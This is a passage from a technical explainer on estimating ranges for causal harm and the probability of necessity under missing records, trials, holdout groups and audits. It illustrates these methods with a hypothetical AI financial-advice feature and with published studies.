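As expected, the published ranges widen when records are missing and narrow when a trial is included, but most of them are too wide. With half the records missing, the visible ones include 1,022 women who died despite taking the drug and 420 men who survived without it. The drug could not have saved any of these patients, who make up 36% of the 4,000, so it could save at most 64%, not the published 73%. Once the trial is included, the share saved cannot exceed the 49% who survived with the drug. With both the trial and complete records, the share saved is a single value, the average of 49% for men and 28% for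 women.

Zaffalon and colleagues say their ranges lie inside the true bounds, which holds only if every run finishes fitting the data. The most likely explanation is that some runs stopped early, because expectation-maximisation tends to slow down when data sit exactly on the limits of what is possible, as these do. A mistake in the set-up could have the same effect. Anyone using the method should check that each run reproduces the observed frequencies. The half-complete records also added nothing here, since the trial alone gives 0.28 to 0.49.

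### Synthetic tests and a palliative-care study

Zaffalon and colleagues also generated 220 artificial causal models with 5 to 17 observed variables, and drew 1,000 to 5,500 records for each dataset. When they started with a selectively recorded trial, adding a second dataset typically shrank the range by more than 60%, and adding a third shrank it by only about another 5%. When they started with a complete trial, the other datasets helped much less. A company with one complete trial should therefore expect modest gains from adding flawed records to it.

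Their applied study examines what would help terminally ill cancer patients in southern Switzerland die at home instead of in hospital. For each of three measures, the algorithm bounds the share of patients who would die at home with the measure but not without it. Ethical rules prevented the researchers from using the original data, so they drew 1,000 artificial records from a model based on it. They hid the records of patients who had both severe symptoms and poor general functioning (weak selection), or at least one of the two (strong selection).

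| Measure | Complete records | Weak selection | Strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home assistance | 27–35% | 29–35% | 22–43% |
| Making the patient aware that death is near | 3–11% | 2–11% | 2–19% |
| Making the family aware | 4–11% | 4–12% | 0–19% |

Home assistance ranks first even under strong selection, because its lowest value, 22%, is above the others' highest, 19%. However, the three-point gap is small, and the ranges ignore sampling error in the 1,000 records. The model also assumes that no hidden cause affects both the care a patient gets and where they die.

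The search also appears to have been incomplete. In the table, the lower end for home assistance rose from 27% to 29% under weak selection, but hiding records cannot narrow the true range. Zaffalon and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and attribute it to the limited number of runs.

### Where the search falls short

Even when every run finishes, the range can be too narrow, because runs from random starts may never reach the extremes. If the results were spread evenly over the true range, 300 runs would miss each end by about a third of 1% of the range's width, on average. But models with many response types tend to produce results that cluster in the middle. *Bounding Counterfactuals under Selection Bias* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2022) derives the probability that the true ends lie within a chosen distance of those found, assuming that the results follow a particular family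 of distributions. In the later synthetic tests, the median probability of an error below 10% at each end was 99.9%, but in a quarter of cases it was 92% or less. This calculation cannot detect runs that stopped too soon. If a company tells a regulator that its feature harms *at most* a certain number of people, a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

The algorithm also needs the number of missing records, or at least an upper limit on it. The invented company can work this out from its million customers and 3,560 log entries. The editors of a public database don't know how many people to add as missing records.

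A third limit is that the selection rule must be deterministic, so records with the same values are either all kept or all dropped. The company's log keeps one in ten of the users' losses and one in fifty of the non-users', which no deterministic rule based only on use and loss can do. The analyst could add a variable for whether each person reports losses, but would then need limits on the reporting rates to learn much. In a linear programme, the analyst can enter such limits directly as inequalities, so it suits incident logs better than this algorithm.

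Selection can also affect a trial if some people are more likely to enrol than others. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) gives a test for when this matters. The analyst draws a second copy of the causal diagram, for the world in which the experimenter sets the treatment, and checks whether enrolment is connected to the outcome in that copy. If it is not, the trial's results hold for everyone. If measured characteristics account for the connection, the analyst can reweight the results.

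Suppose first-time investors are 20% of the company's customers but 50% of its trial volunteers, and 9% of them have a loss with the feature, compared with 4% of other people. The estimated risk would be 6.5% in the trial and 5% after reweighting the volunteers to match the company's customers. The correction fails if people enrolled for an unrecorded reason that also affects their losses.

### Why estimated ranges come out too narrow

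All these methods treat the observed percentages as exact. In the hypertension example, Shu and colleagues conclude that more than half of patients fit the pattern, because the lower bound is 50.9%. But with 300 patients on each treatment and 900 sets of records, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about six points, so the true lower bound could be 45%.

Sampling error also makes the estimated range narrower, on average, than the true one. The lower end is the largest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high. The upper end is the smallest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too low.

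The company's revised feature leaves the risk of a loss at 4% in both trial groups, so the true lower bound on the share harmed is zero. With 10,000 people in each group, chance will make the feature look worse in about half of all trials and better in the other half. The formula keeps the estimated increase in risk when the feature looks worse and uses zero when it looks better. The estimated lower bound therefore averages about 0.11%, or 1,100 people harmed per million, even if the feature harms nobody.

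Splitting people into small groups makes this problem much worse. If the company divided the same trial into 100 groups by age and income, calculated a lower bound for each and averaged them, the false minimum would be around 1%, or 10,000 people per million. A claimant could therefore produce seemingly strong evidence of harm by dividing the data into enough small groups.

Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, provide estimators that avoid this problem if few people belong to groups in which two terms are nearly equal. Analysts can make this condition more plausible by using fewer, broader groups, but this widens the range. The condition is hard to test, and it clearly fails for a feature that has no effect on anyone.

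The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, does not fix the problem either. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, explain that the standard bootstrap fails where two terms tie. They recommend a modified method that shifts the estimates by small simulated errors and measures how far the bounds move.

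### Confidence intervals for a range

A confidence interval can aim to contain the whole range or only the true value. The second aim is easier. When the range is wide, the true value can be close to one end but not both, so only one end is likely to cause a miss. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski used this in 2004 to construct shorter intervals. They extend each end by C standard errors, where C solves

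Φ(C + width of the range / larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) explains, C is about 1.645 when the range is wide compared with its sampling error, and rises to the familiar 1.96 when the two ends meet.

For the company's trial with 10,000 people in each group, the estimated range for the share harmed is 1% to 5%, and the Imbens–Manski interval is 0.5% to 5.4%. Using a critical value of 1.96 would give almost the same result, 0.4% to 5.4%.

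The difference matters more near a legal threshold. In the example, the lower bound on PN is 0.60, above the 0.5 a claimant needs. If the usage data cover all million people, the only sampling error comes from the trial's control group. With 10,000 people in that group, the lower end of the interval is 0.49, just short of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 11,500 people.

These calculations assume that the estimated ends are roughly normally distributed, which is not true near a tie or when there are few events. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) uses a more cautious method that also works with a linear programme. The analyst puts an exact confidence interval around each observed percentage, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values at the same time in at least 95% of samples, and then computes the bounds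 while letting every percentage vary within its interval. In the example, with 10,000 people in each trial group and complete usage data, the range for the share harmed widens from 1.8%–5.0% to about 1.4%–5.5%.

### How many people are enough?

Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculated how much data is needed to keep the 95% margin of error below five percentage points for both the lower and upper bounds on the share harmed. The amount needed for each bound depends on which term of the formula sets it.

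| What sets the end of the range | People in the trial | People in the usage data |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage | 385 | 385 |
| The difference between two percentages | 1,537 | 1,537 |
| Four percentages, from both datasets | 6,147 | 6,147 |

In 1,000 simulations of each of two models, the lower end was sometimes above the true value with samples of 385 or 1,537, but never with samples of 6,147.

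Cheng and colleagues reduced the largest requirement to 1,921 of each by using the fact that errors in independent samples partly cancel, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that the errors in all four percentages could be at their worst together. In their simulations, the average error fell below five points with fewer than 300 people, but a margin of error should also cover unlucky samples, whose errors are larger than average.

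Neither figure is very useful for the financial feature, because a five-point margin is wider than the range from 1% to 5%. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so cutting the margin to half a point would multiply the sample of 1,921 by 100. These figures also assume the worst case, in which every percentage is near 50%. For a known risk of about 4%, the company can use the actual variance, which is lower, and so needs a smaller sample for the same margin. To estimate the minimum of 18,000 attributable losses to within 1,000, it would need about 148,000 people in its control group, provided it had complete usage data.

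### When harm affects one person in 100,000

Suppose a severe harm, such as a hospital admission, affects one person in 100,000 without a system and two in 100,000 with it. With unlimited data, a trial would show that the system harms between one and two people in 100,000. But a sample of 1,921 people would almost certainly contain no cases.

Even a million people in each group would give about 20 cases with the system and 10 without it. Exact intervals with joint 95% confidence would then run from 11 to 33 cases per million with the system and from 4 to 20 without it. The share harmed could be from zero to 33 per million. The company would need about 29 million people in each group to estimate the lower bound to within a fifth of its value.

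Usage data can supply most of those people, but not a control group. Suppose a product has 100 million users with complete medical follow-up, and 2,000 of them have the event. The company also withholds the system from a random million people who would otherwise use it, and 10 of them have the event. The best estimate is that 1,000 of the 2,000 cases would have happened anyway, so the system caused at least 1,000. But 10 cases are so few that the true number could be anywhere from about 480 to 1,840, which puts the minimum caused by the system anywhere from about 160 to 1,520. Adding another 100 million users would hardly narrow this range, whereas withholding the system from ten million people would narrow it by about two-thirds.

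## Narrowing the range with assumptions and new data

With complete records and the trial, the analyst could conclude that the feature caused between 18,000 and 30,000 of the users' losses. With only the incident log and rough guesses about reporting, the analyst's range was 0 to 50,000. An analyst can narrow either range by adding assumptions or collecting more data. Adding assumptions takes little effort, but a false one can put the answer entirely outside the true range.

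### Assuming that the feature never prevents a loss

Under monotonicity, the assumption that the feature does not prevent harm to anyone, the range narrows to a single number. The share harmed then equals the net effect, which is 1%, and PN equals the lower end of its range.

The assumption has a consequence that an analyst can test. Each person's actual outcome is either Y1 or Y0, so if Y1 is never the better of the two, the risk under free choice must lie between the trial's two risks:

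P(Y0=1) ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ P(Y1=1)

In the example this would mean 4% ≤ 5.8% ≤ 5%, which is false. The 0.8-point difference between 5.8% and 5% is the minimum share of people spared, and it matches the 8,000 non-users in the earlier subtraction. An analyst with only the trial would have missed the problem, because 5% is more than 4%, and would have reported 10,000 people harmed per million when the true number is at least 18,000. The test also needs a fairly large trial. The 0.8-point gap is nearly four standard errors with 10,000 people in the group given the feature, but little more than one with 1,000.

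The data do not rule out monotonicity among users alone, which would make PN exactly 0.60 and the attributable count 18,000. But the feature raised users' losses from 12,000 to 30,000, so the number of users it harmed is 18,000 plus the number it spared. If it spared 2,000 users, it harmed 20,000. The count reaches 30,000 only if the feature spared all 12,000 users who would have had a loss without it.

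An analyst who cannot defend the assumption that the feature spared nobody may still be able to defend a limit on how many users it spared. If the feature saved at most a quarter of those 12,000 users, the attributable count is between 18,000 and 21,000. The company's liability is smallest under monotonicity, and every user it claims to have saved from a loss adds one to the number it must have harmed.

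Monotonicity is easier to accept for some other exposures. Cuellar and Kennedy (2019), in *A nonparametric projection-based estimator for the probability of causation*, reanalysed an experiment in western Kenya, where a local charity built concrete structures around randomly chosen springs to keep the water clean. For an average child who was exposed to the dirtier water and had diarrhoea, they estimated PN at 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.13. Few people would argue that dirty water protects children from diarrhoea. Without monotonicity, however, 0.12 would be only a lower bound on PN, and the narrow interval would reflect uncertainty in estimating that bound rather than the full uncertainty about PN.

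### Systems that shorten a list of options

Some AI systems help people by removing options, and here researchers use "monotonicity" in a different sense. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study a system that gives an expert a list of possible labels for an image and requires the expert to pick one of them. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the list. They consider two assumptions about the length of the list:

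- Counterfactual monotonicity: if the right answer is on a short list and on a longer list that contains it, anyone who would pick it from the longer list would also pick it from the short one.
- Interventional monotonicity: in the same situation, experts are at least as likely to pick the right answer from the short list as from the longer one.

Assuming counterfactual monotonicity narrows the range of possible harm to a single value. Under this assumption, the system's list of suggested answers harms an expert if and only if the expert would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. Researchers can count these cases from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system. However, no experiment can verify the assumption, because it compares the answers one person would give to the same question under two different lists.

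An experiment can verify interventional monotonicity, but that assumption gives only a range. The lower end is the same count as before. The upper end adds all the cases in which the expert would be wrong alone and the list includes the right answer. Experts make no more mistakes with such lists than without them, but in the worst case all their mistakes with the lists are on questions they would have got right alone.

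Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 32,431 answers from 145 people who had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and on another 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used the lists. Their main experiments assume counterfactual monotonicity. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and on the most distorted photographs, the most accurate systems caused harm in more than 1% of cases. A designer who capped harm at 1% would therefore have to give up some accuracy on those photographs, but almost none on easier ones.

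They report that the range under interventional monotonicity is often wide. On the most distorted photographs, people alone were wrong about 23% of the time, so the range could be up to 23 percentage points wide.

The result would apply to a financial product that made people choose from a shortlist of funds, but not to the advice feature, which leaves every option open and causes harm by persuading people.

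### Splitting people by characteristics

Characteristics that the company recorded before anyone used the feature can narrow the range without any assumption about how the feature works. The analyst calculates bounds for each group and averages them. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that this gives sharp bounds on the share harmed when the data come from a trial. If z is the group a person belongs to, the bounds are:

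Σ P(z) × max{0, P(Y1=1, given z) − P(Y0=1, given z)} ≤ share harmed ≤ Σ P(z) × min{P(Y1=1, given z), P(Y0=0, given z)}

Suppose half of the company's customers are novices and half are experienced investors.

| | Share of people | Risk with the feature | Risk without it | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 8% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Experienced investors | 50% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
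| Everyone | 100% | 5% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

The overall risks are the same as before, but the lower end rises from 1.0% to 2.5%, whereas the complete usage data raised it only to 1.8%. The split also shows that monotonicity fails, even without usage data, because the feature must spare at least 3% of experienced investors.

All of this gain comes from the feature having opposite effects in the two groups. If it had raised the risk from 3% to 4% among novices and from 5% to 6% among experienced investors, the lower end would have stayed at 1.0%. The upper end stays at 5.0% because it can fall only if the risks with and without the feature add up to more than 100% in some group.

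In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki and Cai (2012) used records of 192 breast cancer patients in Alberta to bound the share who would die with a high receptor level but survive with a low one. Splitting the patients by cancer stage lowered the upper bound on that share from 23.7% to 16.8%, and the upper bound on the probability of necessity (PN) from 1.00 to 0.78. Both lower bounds stayed at zero. The improvement came entirely from stage 3, where 60% of patients with a high receptor level died, compared with 86% of those with a low one. Only 29 patients were at that stage, so the narrower ranges depend on very few people. They also depend on the assumption that, within each stage, nothing else affected both receptor level and survival.

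To narrow the bounds on past harm, the company also needs usage data for each group. Suppose that, of the 58,000 losses under free choice, novices had 35,000 and experienced investors had 23,000. Based on the trial, novices would have had 15,000 losses without the feature, and experienced investors 25,000. The feature therefore caused at least 20,000 losses among novices. Because the groups are now counted separately, the 2,000 fewer losses among experienced investors no longer offset any of these. The lower bound on the attributable count rises from 18,000 to 20,000, and the lower bound on PN rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

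The characteristics must be from before the exposure. If the company grouped people by how much they traded after the trial began, heavy traders with the feature might be quite different from heavy traders without it, and random assignment would no longer make the two groups comparable.

Kallus applied his bounds to a French trial that compared standard unemployment benefits with counselling from private or public providers. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The data were consistent with the move harming nobody until Kallus included the participants' characteristics. The lower bound on the share harmed then rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been better served by the private counsellors. Kallus concedes that the characteristics were not very informative. The method cannot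 identify who was harmed.

Dividing data into many small groups can create false evidence of harm, as the company's revised feature showed. Kallus avoids this by using one part of the data to predict which people a change will hurt, and another part to measure its average effect on them. If the predictions are poor, the group will include people the change helps, so the estimated minimum will tend to be too low.

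The same formulas apply if the company offers the feature to only some customers. Offering the feature only to experienced investors would harm at most 1% of all customers, and possibly nobody.

### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

A company may have dozens of characteristics on file, but it cannot split people by all of them at once, because even fifteen yes-or-no characteristics produce 32,768 combinations. Deja cites a simulation with five million trial records and five million usage records, where only 529 of those combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both datasets.

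Deja's solution is to learn a few useful groups. A model uses people's characteristics to predict what they would choose and their outcomes with the treatment, without it and under free choice. An algorithm then puts people with similar predictions in the same group. Any grouping based on characteristics from before the exposure gives valid bounds, so a poor grouping makes the range wider than necessary but doesn't make it wrong.

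In one set of simulations, the population consisted of three kinds of people, and 85% of each kind had the same response type. Without groups, the range for the share whose outcome depended on the treatment was 25.3 points wide. Using the characteristics fully would have cut it to 13.0 points. With 1,500 people, the learned groups cut it to 14.9 points, which is 85% of the possible narrowing. They still achieved 80% of the possible narrowing when Deja added strong but irrelevant patterns to the characteristics. Ordinary clustering, which ignores outcomes, grouped people by the irrelevant patterns and did not narrow the range.

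The method did less well in harder settings. When only 60% of each kind of person had the same response type, the learned groups achieved 71% of the possible narrowing, or 57% with the irrelevant patterns. With 300 people instead of 1,500, these figures fell to 17% and 10%.

Deja also addresses the tendency of estimated ranges to be too narrow, using half of the data to choose which term of the formula to use for each end of the range and the other half to compute the estimate. The 95% intervals contained each end of the true range in 93% to 100% of simulations, compared with 78.5% to 100% for the standard method. This better coverage comes with wider intervals. With 300 people, the new interval was 47.7 points wide, compared with 42.7 for a standard interval without any groups, and it became narrower than the standard one only with samples of 900 or more.

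A company studying rare harm should expect the range to narrow by much less than 80%, because the outcomes in Deja's simulations were common. In a simulated population where the treatment helped some kinds of people and hurt others, nearly all the narrowing came from the upper end. For the financial feature, grouping is likely to move only the lower end.

### Causal diagrams and mediators

Partial knowledge of the causal diagram can narrow the range further, though usually not by much. Xie and Li simulated 1,000 populations with one confounder and one mediator, a step through which the exposure affects the outcome. The range for the share harmed averaged 28.3 percentage points wide using neither variable, 24.2 using the confounder and 23.1 using both. Adding the mediator also makes the calculation nonconvex, so a solver can stop too soon and report a range that is too narrow.

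A mediator can still lower the upper end of the range when harm is rare. Suppose the advice affects losses only by changing whether people move their money. With the feature, 15% of people move it, compared with 10% without. Of those who move it, 22% have a loss, compared with 2% of those who don't. These figures reproduce the trial's risks of 5% and 4%. A formula from Shu and colleagues then limits the share harmed to 22% × 15% + 2% × 10% = 3.5%, instead of 5.0%.

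That limit fails if the advice also affects where people move their money, or if a taste for risk makes some people more likely both to move it and to lose it. Shu and colleagues have a weaker formula for cases where the exposure can also affect the outcome directly. It lowered the upper end of the range in only 8.2% of their simulated populations with yes-or-no variables, and almost never when the variables had more than two values.

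### Following up a random sample

None of these methods reveals how many losses are missing from the log. To find out, the company can choose people at random, whether or not they have reported anything, and check their bank records for losses.

The audit in the linear-programming example put the reporting rate at 8% to 12% for users and 1.5% to 2.5% for non-users. Suppose the company checks more non-users and narrows the range for their rate to between 1.6% and 2.24%.

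| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the log | 3,000 | 560 |
| Reporting rates from the audit | 8% to 12% | 1.6% to 2.24% |
| Fewest losses | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Most losses | 37,500 | 35,000 |

Without the feature there would have been 40,000 losses, so the feature caused at least 25,000 + 25,000 − 40,000 = 10,000 losses and at most 37,500. PN is therefore at least 10,000 / 25,000 = 0.40. Before any audit, PN could have been anywhere from 0 to 1.

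Checking about 1,000 random users and 8,000 random non-users would give limits roughly this tight if the company estimated losses directly from the sample. If 4% of the sampled non-users had a loss, about 28,000 of all 700,000 did. Estimating the reporting rate by looking up each sampled loss in the log would be much harder, because the log contains only one in fifty non-user losses. Measuring a 2% rate to within 0.3 points would take about 8,400 losses, which would require checking about 210,000 non-users. Once a company has a good random sample, the log adds very little to the count, although the company may still use it to learn what went wrong in particular cases.

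Random follow-up works less well when some people cannot be traced. Even with a very large sample, if the company could not trace 10% of the people in it, the minimum number of losses would fall to 27,000 for users and 25,200 for non-users. The lower end of the attributable count would then be 12,200, compared with 18,000 if the company traced everyone. The method also does not help with very rare harm, which a sample of 9,000 people would probably miss.

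### Permanent holdout groups

The figure of 40,000 losses without the feature comes from the trial's control group. Without a control group, the lower bound on the attributable count would be zero, however good the other records were. A permanent holdout is a random group of customers who never get the feature while it is on sale. It lets the company measure slow damage that a 90-day trial would miss, and update the baseline when markets change.

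Using a holdout of 10,000 people, or 1% of its customers, the company could estimate the 40,000 losses to within about 3,800. The lower end of the attributable count would have the same margin of error. A holdout of 100,000 would cut the margin to about 1,200, but the company would have to withhold the feature from a tenth of its customers.

Holdouts can deteriorate over time. If their members start using a rival's assistant, the comparison is no longer with people who get no AI advice. New customers must also enter the holdout at the same random rate, or it will gradually become a group of long-standing customers. A company that has already launched a feature can withdraw it from a random group of users, but that measures the effect of stopping and misses earlier harm, such as a loss from moving a pension on the assistant's advice.

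The people outside the holdout already form the free-choice arm of a preference design. The company only has to follow up a random sample of them, over the same period and by the same method as it uses for the holdout.

### Overlap between two logs

If following up a random sample is impossible, a second log may help. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is tagged. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists of people.

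Suppose a financial ombudsman has a list of 1,500 users of the feature who had a loss, and 150 of them are also in the company's log of 3,000. The log then contains 10% of the ombudsman's cases. If it also contains 10% of all other users' losses, the total is 3,000 / 10% = 30,000. In general, the estimate is the size of one list times the size of the other, divided by the number of cases on both.

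The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that a person on one is no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. But people who complain to the company may also be more likely to complain to an ombudsman. If that doubled the overlap to 300, the estimate would halve to 15,000, which would be too low. The estimate would be too high if the company compensates people who complain, so that they never go to the ombudsman, or if the lists spell names differently and the analyst misses some matches. Users who never connect their loss with the advice will be on neither list, which makes the estimate too low.

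Instead of assuming that the company's log and the ombudsman's list are independent, an analyst can assume a limit on how dependent they are. Suppose a loss missing from the ombudsman's list is at least a third as likely to be in the company's log as a loss on the list, and at most equally likely. The total number of user losses is then between 30,000 and 87,000, and the trial lowers the maximum to 50,000.

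For non-users, the overlap between the ombudsman's records and the log would probably be too small to be useful. If the ombudsman had records of 700 of their losses, only about 14 would also be in the log, and the margin of error on the estimated total would be about 50%. Public AI incident logs are a poor choice for this method because the best-known ones draw on the same press coverage. An incident in one is likely to be in another, so the overlap would make both look far more complete than they are.

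### Which methods to try first

The table ranks four steps by how much they narrow the attributable count for the effort involved. It leaves out sampling error in the control group.

| Step | Range before | Range after | Width removed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up a random sample | 0–50,000 | 10,000–37,500 | 22,500 | Tracing about 9,000 people |
| Keep a holdout, given that sample | 0–37,500 | 10,000–37,500 | 10,000 | Withholding the feature from 10,000 people |
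| Split people by experience, given complete records | 18,000–30,000 | 20,000–30,000 | 2,000 | Very little, if the data are on file |
| Follow up everyone instead of a sample | 10,000–37,500 | 18,000–30,000 | 15,500 | Tracing a million people |

The lower end of the range stays at zero unless the company has both the holdout and the sample. Even perfect records cannot raise it without a holdout, and a holdout cannot raise it if the log is the only record. A company that already has a trial should start with the sample. One that is about to launch a feature should set up the holdout first, because it can trace people later but cannot undo their exposure.

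Splitting people into groups is worth trying whenever the data exist, even though it narrows the range only slightly here. Mediators and second logs are the last options to try because both depend on independence assumptions that are hard to check and often false.

Monotonicity would rank first if only width mattered, because assuming it reduces the range to a single number without new data. In the example, the assumption is false for the population as a whole and can't be verified for users. An analyst who wants to apply it to users should report 18,000 alongside the range of 18,000 to 30,000, and state how many users the feature must have spared from harm for the true number to be higher.

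## Deciding when a range can replace a single estimate

A range can replace a single estimate when both of its ends lead to the same decision. If the decision depends on a threshold, the whole range must lie on one side of it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how researchers turn evidence into advice, describes the opposite case, in which a policy's possible effects include both positive and negative values, so the data do not show whether adopting it would do good.

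### A limit on harm

Suppose a regulator will order the company to withdraw the advice feature if the feature causes more than a set number of losses. The table compares four possible limits with the ranges for the attributable count.

| Limit | Log and trial (0–50,000) | With the audit (10,000–37,500) | Complete records and trial (18,000–30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Open | Exceeded | Exceeded |
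| 15,000 | Open | Open | Exceeded |
| 25,000 | Open | Open | Open |
| 40,000 | Open | Not exceeded | Not exceeded |

Complete records would add nothing to the audit if the limit were 5,000 or 40,000, and even complete records would not settle the question if it were 25,000. The regulator should set the limit before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can pick a limit that gives the answer they want.

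Some decisions about withdrawal don't need a range. With complete records, we know that users would have had 18,000 fewer losses without the feature, however many it harmed or spared. The range matters only if the regulator gives extra weight to harm, as Richens and colleagues propose. In their approach, each unit of harm counts 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit, where λ is the "harm aversion". Suppose the feature's other benefits are worth as much as preventing 40,000 losses. If harm counts 1.5 times as much as benefit, the feature's weighted net harm is between 27,000 and 33,000 losses, so it should stay. If harm counts three times as much, the weighted net harm is between 54,000 and 78,000 losses, so it should go. The decision depends on where the true value lies in the range only for weights between about 1.7 and 2.2.

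Companies often keep a feature unless a trial finds statistically significant harm. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski objects to the same habit in medicine. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real effect. The theory of testing doesn't justify those figures or account for how large a loss each mistake causes. Manski would multiply the chance of each mistake by the size of the resulting loss. If a trial has a 5% chance of removing a harmless feature that prevents 1,000 losses, the expected loss is 50. If it has a 20% chance of keeping a feature that causes 10,000 extra losses, the expected loss is 2,000.

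### Choosing between versions when the range is not decisive

Suppose 5% of people who use the current version of the feature suffer a loss. In a trial of a new version, 4% of participants can't be traced, so the new version's risk could be anywhere from 2% to 6%. The company still has to choose between them, and Manski describes three rules it could use. In the formulas, w(c, s) is how well choice c turns out if s is true.

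| Rule | Formula | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected welfare | max over c of Σ P(s) × w(c, s) | The new version, if every risk from 2% to 6% is equally likely |
| Maximin (best worst case) | max over c of min over s of w(c, s) | The current version, because 5% is better than 6% |
| Minimax regret | min over c of max over s of [best possible w in s − w(c, s)] | The new version |

Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The maximum regret is three percentage points for keeping the current version and one for switching, so switching is the minimax-regret choice.

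If the company can give different people different versions, the minimax-regret rule gives some people the new version and the rest the old one. The share who get the new version is its largest possible advantage divided by the sum of its largest possible advantage and largest possible disadvantage, here 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The regret is then at most 0.75 points. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that if the data can only narrow the answer to a range, the maximum regret stays above zero even with unlimited data. Better tracing of the people who drop out would therefore help, but a larger trial with the same dropout rate would not.

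The rule gives a sensible answer for the company's offer-only test, which put the net effect of giving everyone the feature between −1 and +69 points. Under the rule, one customer in 70 should get the feature, or about 14,000 of the million. That is roughly the size of an ordinary trial, and the rollout would be a trial if the company chose those customers at random.

The choice of rule is still a value judgement. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) compares many such rules and concludes that none is optimal in every sense, although they all agree when the data give a single value. One rule from healthcare keeps the standard treatment unless the lower end of the estimated range for the new treatment's benefit is above zero. That rule would keep the company's current version. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023)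 proves that, with sample data, many procedures can satisfy minimax regret equally well, so two analysts could both follow that rule and make different recommendations. A company should therefore name its rule and procedure in advance.

### Ranking risks and following trends

Ranges are enough for a ranking if they are far enough apart to put the important items in order. Suppose the advice feature caused 18,000 to 30,000 losses, a tax tool 6,000 to 14,000 and a budgeting tool 2,000 to 9,000. The order of the tax and budgeting tools is uncertain because their ranges overlap, but a safety team that can investigate only one product at a time can still see that the advice feature comes first.

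Two versions can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap, because the same unknown may affect both ranges. Suppose two versions have equally many users, and the log holds 3,000 reports for the first and 1,500 for the second. If between 5% and 30% of losses reach the log, the first version caused 10,000 to 60,000 losses and the second caused 5,000 to 30,000. But if the reporting rate is the same for both, the first caused twice as many losses as the second. That order would be wrong only if the first version's users were more than twice as likely to report a loss.

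The same reasoning supports the view of Mengesha and colleagues that stable reporting bias distorts trends less than totals. If reporting may not be stable, the analyst can also put limits on how much the reporting rate changed. Suppose reports doubled in a year, while the reporting rate rose or fell by a factor of at most 1.5. True losses then grew by between 33% and 200%. If reports rose by only 20%, the true change could be anything from a 20% fall to an 80% rise, so the analyst could not tell whether losses grew.

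Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an uncertainty factor, u. For example, a total of 1,000 with u = 3 has a 95% range from about 333 to 3,000. They then draw thousands of values for harm and exposure in each period and count how often each trend appears. They offer no model for choosing u, and they draw the errors for the two periods independently. If the bias is stable, the errors should move together and largely cancel, so this method overstates the uncertainty about the trend. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a quantity when experts' plausible range for it spans more than a factor of 100, which is better than publishing an estimate too uncertain to use.

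Harm events can also rise or fall without a change in counterfactual harm, the harm that would not have occurred without the assistant. A market crash, for example, would raise users' losses whatever the assistant told them. A permanent holdout group without access to the assistant would show how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

### Compensating individuals

Civil courts usually require the claimant to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. On one reading, this means the probability of necessity (PN) must be above one half for people like the claimant.

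| Records, with the trial | PN | Result under this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Log and assumed reporting rates | 0 to 1 | The claimant has shown nothing |
| Log and audit | 0.40 to 1 | Open |
| Complete records | 0.60 to 1 | The claimant clears the line |

The last result also needs a control group large enough to keep sampling error from putting the lower end below one half.

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, discuss this reading using benfluorex, a diabetes drug that many people in France took to lose weight. In 2010 a French health agency attributed about 500 deaths over thirty years to it. A study of 27 patients with unexplained heart-valve disease and 54 controls found an adjusted odds ratio of 17.1, and a study of over a million diabetics found a risk ratio of 3.1. If these ratios were causal and applied to a particular woman with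 the disease, PN for her would be at least 1 − 1/17.1 = 0.94 or 1 − 1/3.1 = 0.68. Either figure exceeds the threshold, but these conditions are hard to meet, since the studies address whether the drug can cause the disease and the court has to decide whether it caused hers.

A risk ratio above 2 puts PN above one half, which has led some experts to treat a ratio below 2 as a defence. Dawid and colleagues warn that this is a mistake, because the formula gives only a lower bound on PN. For example, the risk ratio in the company's own trial is 5% / 4% = 1.25, but complete records show that PN among actual users is at least 0.60.

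### From a group to one claimant

Whether a claim holds can depend on the choice of comparison group. In the earlier split of customers into novices and experienced investors, suppose novices had 22,000 of the users' 30,000 losses.

| Users | Losses with the feature | Losses the same users would have had without it | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22,000 | 2,000 | 0.91 to 1 |
| Experienced investors | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0 to 1 |
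| All users | 30,000 | 12,000 | 0.67 to 1 |

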